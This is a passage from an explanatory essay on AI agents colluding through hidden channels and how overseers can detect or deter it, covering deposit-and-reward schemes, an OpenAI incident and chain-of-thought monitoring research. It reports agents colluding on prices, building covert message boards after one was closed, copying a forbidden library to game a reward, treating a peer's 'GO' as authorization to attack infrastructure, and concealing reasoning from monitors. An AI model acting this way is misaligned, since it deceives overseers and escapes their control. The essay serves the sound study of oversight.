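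With no deposit at stake, every agent colluded. With minimal randomness in the models' responses, Gemini's collusion rate fell to 0% at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek's at 2,000. With more random responses, the rates for all the models came close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the scheme. Without a reward for reporting, GPT's collusion rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%, and DeepSeek's climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000. A larger penalty should deter more, so DeepSeek's rebound may just be noise or a quirk of the model. Without anonymity for reporters, DeepSeek's rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

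In the payoff model, the forfeited deposit is part of C, and the reward makes the alternative to colluding worth more than zero. The scheme also raises d, and a better code can't prevent this, because a receiver has to understand the code to use it and so can report it.

The agents in this study responded to a description of the scheme, without any training. The scheme also needs an honest manager who can verify reports. False reporters ended up with about 6,000, compared with 7,000 for honest agents, only because the manager rejected their accusations. Finally, the scheme depends on each agent caring about its own balance. Agents that share a single reward, like Alice and Bob, would have little reason to report each other.

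### Permitted channels and permission to stop

Agents may have less use for a hidden channel if they have an approved one, because the hidden channel's B is then only what the approved one doesn't provide. OpenAI's experience is ambiguous. Its agents improvised channels on tasks where they had no collaboration tool, so the tool might have met some of the need. But OpenAI thinks the agents picked up the habit from training with that tool. An approved channel also wouldn't have provided everything the agents were looking for, which included ways to cheat on the test.

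Closing a channel makes sending harder, which raises k, because agents have to find another way to communicate. After OpenAI's repair cleared the first message board, agents soon built another, using what Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a completely different mechanism. B was as high as before because the agents still had impossible tasks and expected to gain from each other's help.

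OpenAI's training changes since the incident are aimed more at B. It is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the payoff model, this raises the value of silence. With the original figures and no penalty, the hidden channel is worth 5 to a stuck agent. If the agent can earn 6 by correctly reporting that its task is broken, it does better to stop, even if nobody monitors its messages. But the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones, or agents could learn to give up too easily.

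OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and others that teach them to stay within their original task and permissions when they meet persuasive peers. During the incident, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. A receiver that ignored such messages would reduce q, the chance that a message has its intended effect, and the sender would have less reason to post them.

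OpenAI's August account gives no figures for the effect of these environments, but it reports that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same cybersecurity test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. This may not contradict the market experiment, in which a written ban achieved very little, because OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions and measured attacks on infrastructure rather than collusion.

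### Using a copy of the receiver as a monitor

An overseer who runs the agents can inspect their internal activity, as the probes do, or use a copy of an agent to interpret its messages, whereas a bat has to learn from the outside what frog calls mean. Either of the overseer's methods could increase d without any change in what the agents send.

Anwar and colleagues explain why a copy can help. They divide a monitor's error into two parts. The information gap is how poorly the monitor predicts what the model will do after a given text. The elicitation error is how poorly it judges whether a given action is misbehaviour. The accuracy it loses, compared with an ideal monitor, is limited by their sum:

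*accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))*

If the two errors add up to 0.02, the monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the ideal. A monitor that uses the monitored model to predict the next action has no information gap, because it responds to the text exactly as the model does. This fits an earlier finding, which Anwar and colleagues cite, that the best monitor for a model trained to hide its reasoning was the model itself.

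For the pricing agents, an overseer could do the equivalent by showing a message to a copy of the receiver and observing what price it sets. The copy would need the receiver's private instructions and memory as well as its weights, since the code might depend on them. The overseer would still have to decide whether the price was collusive. Asking the copy about the message would be less reliable than observing its price, because the copy might decode the message without reporting what it means.

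### Should the monitor's verdict enter training?

Because training on a monitor's verdict can lower d, some people think the verdict should never affect training. The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's output and never on whatever they use to detect misbehavior, because otherwise they teach the model to defeat the one method that would have exposed the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, the paper on Baker and colleagues' experiment at OpenAI, says more cautiously that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" because it is hard to tell when reasoning has become misleading. They would avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought and give up the benefits it would have brought.

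That drawback can be considerable, because training keeps rewarding misbehaviour that is plainly visible to the monitor until someone acts on it. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access anyway, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. Its chain of thought included the question of whether this was allowed. OpenAI later found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

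Developers can act on the record without adding it to the reward. They can repair the task, grade how the agent did the work, or stop the run. OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds for intervening during training. When a monitor raises one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company believes its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

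Keeping the verdict out of training does not guarantee a readable record either. Reasoning became misleading even without a monitor on two of Anwar and colleagues' three tasks, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalties on the output alone can have a similar effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* argues that the danger depends on whether a reward conflicts with what the model needs to write. In a task that required tracking coin flips, for example, a length penalty forced the model to use abbreviations that people could no longer interpret with confidence. By that reasoning, a penalty on collusive messages is risky as long as collusion still increases reward, because it penalizes text that agents need to write in order to collude.

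The effect also depends on how the monitor's verdict affects the model's reward. In one comparison, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model whenever the monitor's verdict was correct, including when it correctly identified cheating. A model that cheated openly lost no reward when it was caught, so it had no reason to hide. But this method requires knowing the correct verdict for every attempt, and other researchers found only small and inconsistent gains from rewarding a monitor's accuracy.

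Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore readable reasoning without using any verdict. They started with a coding model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to cheat and conceal its cheating. Further training rewarded reasoning that helped to predict the model's output, with most of the pressure on the least informative examples. It also penalized the model if the same reasoning began to lead to different outputs than before, which discouraged it from giving old words a new private meaning.

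| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that solved the problem | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest attempts wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 programs, undetected cheats would fall from about 850 to 170. Most of that improvement comes from the model cheating less, since the monitor still misses more than half of the remaining cheats. Without the penalty for changed meanings, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest attempts.

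If a model already has a private code, the penalty would help preserve it, so the method might be more useful before a code forms. An overseer of two pricing agents could penalize the receiver for changing how it responds to a given message, which would make it harder for the sender and receiver to adapt to each other. Anwar and colleagues worked only with single models, so it is unclear whether this would stop two agents from developing a code, or how much it would interfere with useful learning between them.
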